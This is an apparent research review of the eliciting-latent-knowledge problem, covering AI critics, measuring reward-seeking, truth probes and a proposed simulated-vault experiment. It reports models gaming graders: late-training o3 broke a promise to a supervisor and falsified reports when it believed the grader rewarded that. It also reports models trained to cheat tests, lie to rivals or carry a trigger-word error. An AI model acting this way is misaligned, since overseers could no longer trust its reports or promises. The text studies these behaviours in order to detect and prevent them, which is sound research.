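The same team ran a smaller test relevant to ARC's idea of using AI critics to find wrong labels. The critic learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. An assistant may therefore detect that a label is wrong and still fail to persuade the overseer to change it.

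Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI assistance can reduce how much a strong model exploits a weaker supervisor. It doesn't show whether the model would answer honestly about facts that the judge could not assess even with the critic's help, because every problem had a checkable answer of the kind the judge was used to, and the model was learning to solve problems rather than report something it already knew.

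### Learning what the grader wants

Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually wrong answers. Such answers might come from a general tendency to sound persuasive rather than from a human simulator, which specifically predicts what the evaluator believes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how reward-seeking a model is, meaning how much its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. ARC has the same difficulty distinguishing its two reporters.

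Their method changes the model's beliefs. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, according to which the grader prefers some feature f and the developers prefer its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of the model's outputs that have the feature, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developers want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, developers want f)

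A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the user and the developer respectively. In most tests, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users often seemed to favour the grader slightly.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

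| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version sometimes recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty, and broke the promise anyway. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The late version also sided with the grader more often than the early one did on neutral matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Its preferences among users, developers and EU law changed little. The increase in siding with the grader was small or uncertain on some of the coding tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

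Training a model to cheat on tests had the same effect. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15.

So at least one real training run moved a model towards doing whatever it predicted would score well, which makes the human simulator seem a less purely theoretical worry. But o3 chose actions, had no separate reporter, and wasn't trained on labels from overseers with AI help. A short training run on answers to factual questions might give a small reporter much less incentive to model its grader.

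### Extrapolating to a stricter evaluator

Harris and colleagues tested an idea similar to the numbered overseers described earlier. During training, they told a model how reliable each example's evaluator was. They then asked it to answer for a more reliable evaluator than any in the training data.

In an arithmetic experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the evaluator gave a reward of 1 for pointing this out and a reward of s for agreeing with the user. The value of s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw a description of it. When the researchers then described an evaluator with s equal to 0, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time. Without descriptions, or with descriptions shuffled between examples, it agreed about 48% of the time. Three of the nine training runs failed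 to produce the effect.

A model with descriptions can evidently extrapolate slightly beyond its evaluators, which ARC thought it might not do. But the step was easy, because the model already knew how to add and had seen honesty rewarded over half of the range: whenever s was below 1, telling the truth earned more than agreeing. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels such as "strong progressive", then asked it for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels, but the original model had scored 82.0% before any of this training. Neither experiment tested a case where the model knew a fact that the evaluator lacked.

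### Whether models store the truth separately

A direct translator can report only what the predictor represents. If the predictor represented just what people would say about the diamond, no set of labels could produce an honest reporter.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran the standard experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Probes are often scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

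The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. Probes worked especially well in the middle layers, where they usually reported the right answer even when the model went on to output the wrong one. A probe is a very simple reporter, so these results are direct evidence for ARC's hope that answers learned on easy cases will carry over to harder ones. But the researchers had added a simple habit to models that already knew the answers, and that habit may be much easier to separate from the truth than a detailed model of what a human would believe.

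*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the labels don't distinguish the truth from something else. In a small game, a model learns a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the labels fit both the true bit and the supposed answer.

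Jayabahu trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, so it was almost perfectly wrong, because it had tracked the answer the model was trained to give. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the truth could still be recovered. This is a small version of ARC's problem, but ARC can't use the same solution because it requires correct labels for cases that developers can't label.

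The layer mattered here too, since the probe trained only on allies also scored 1.000 with rivals when it read some of the earlier layers. This gives some support for penalising a reporter for reading late steps of the computation, at least when the model computes the truth before it computes what to say. The experiment's main weakness is that the prompt stated the secret bit, so a probe could read a copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored no better than chance in the first 16 layers, then rose to 1.000. Jayabahu also found that a direction that was excellent for reading the truth was sometimes poor for changing the model's answers, so the model might not be using that information.

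Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether models represent truth separately from other things, such as human beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that the signal for what people in a past era believed is nearly perpendicular to the signal for truth, as one would hope to see if a model stores human beliefs separately. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answer and tracked its reading as the conversation went on. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reading moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements can classify those statements almost perfectly but get nearly all of them wrong once a "not" is added. This happened in layers 4 to 10 and went away in the middle layers.

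*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona inside a model to act as a reporter that answers in words. The persona detected hidden misbehaviour with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had taught to exploit fictional biases. It sometimes listed the biases even when it had no conversation to examine. Another model wrote the training data, so the persona may have relied partly on shortcuts, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The result still suggests that a reporter trained on answers can access some knowledge that observers could not infer from the output.

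### The missing experiment

A test of the full strategy could use a simulated vault, where researchers know what happened in every case but the overseers don't. The researchers would train a predictor on the simulated footage and include four kinds of theft in the simulation: obvious ones, ones an unaided person could discover, ones a person could discover only with AI help, and ones people couldn't discover even with AI help. The reporter would learn only from labels on the first three kinds and on cases with no theft. The researchers would keep the fourth kind for the final test.

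Before that test, researchers would have to confirm that the overseers miss the held-out thefts and that the predictor detects them. To check the first, a separate group with the same assistants should examine these cases and record their verdicts. Researchers could check the second by giving the predictor pairs of plans that differ only in whether they trigger the fault, and seeing whether it forecasts repeated frames for one and live footage for the other.

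The experiment needs many thousands of labels, and human overseers would be slow and expensive. A weaker AI helped by stronger assistants could supply most of the labels. People would still have to label a sample, since Carro and colleagues found that people and AI judges respond differently to debate. Another group of reporters should learn from the labels of unaided overseers, to show how much the assistance contributes.

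The held-out cases should also include harmless events that the assisted overseers would mistake for theft. In these cases, a direct translator would answer "safe" and an assisted-overseer simulator would answer "gone". Without such cases, a reporter could do well by answering "gone" whenever something looked unfamiliar.

As a further check, researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method, using new documents to teach one copy of the whole system that the overseers know about a particular camera fault and another copy that they don't. A direct translator should give the same answers in both copies, while a simulator's answers might change. But if the answers stayed the same, the reporter might still be a simulator, with a fixed model of the overseers that the documents didn't affect.

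To measure how much computation simulation and translation need, researchers would train two sets of models in a range of sizes. The first set would predict the assisted overseers' verdicts from the video and the actions alone. The second would take the predictor's internals as input and learn the truth about all four kinds of theft, using labels that real developers would not have. The least computation that reaches, say, 99% accuracy would give an upper limit for simulation in the first set and for translation in the second. Researchers could repeat this with larger predictors and more assistance for the overseers to test whether simulation needs less computation relative to translation as predictors grow, as ARC assumes in its argument.

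| Reporter's answers on the held-out cases | If simulation is cheaper | If translation is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly match the truth | Strong support for the strategy, since training found the translator despite its cost | Support for methods that make simulation expensive |
| Mostly match the overseers' mistaken verdicts | The failure ARC describes | A worse failure, since training favours the simulator for some reason other than cost |
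| Match neither | The reporter has generalised badly in some other way | The same |

Researchers would need to repeat the training with different random starting points, because three of Harris and colleagues' nine runs behaved quite differently from the rest. They would also need many held-out thefts. If a reporter caught all 300 thefts in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and this bound applies only to thefts like those in the test.
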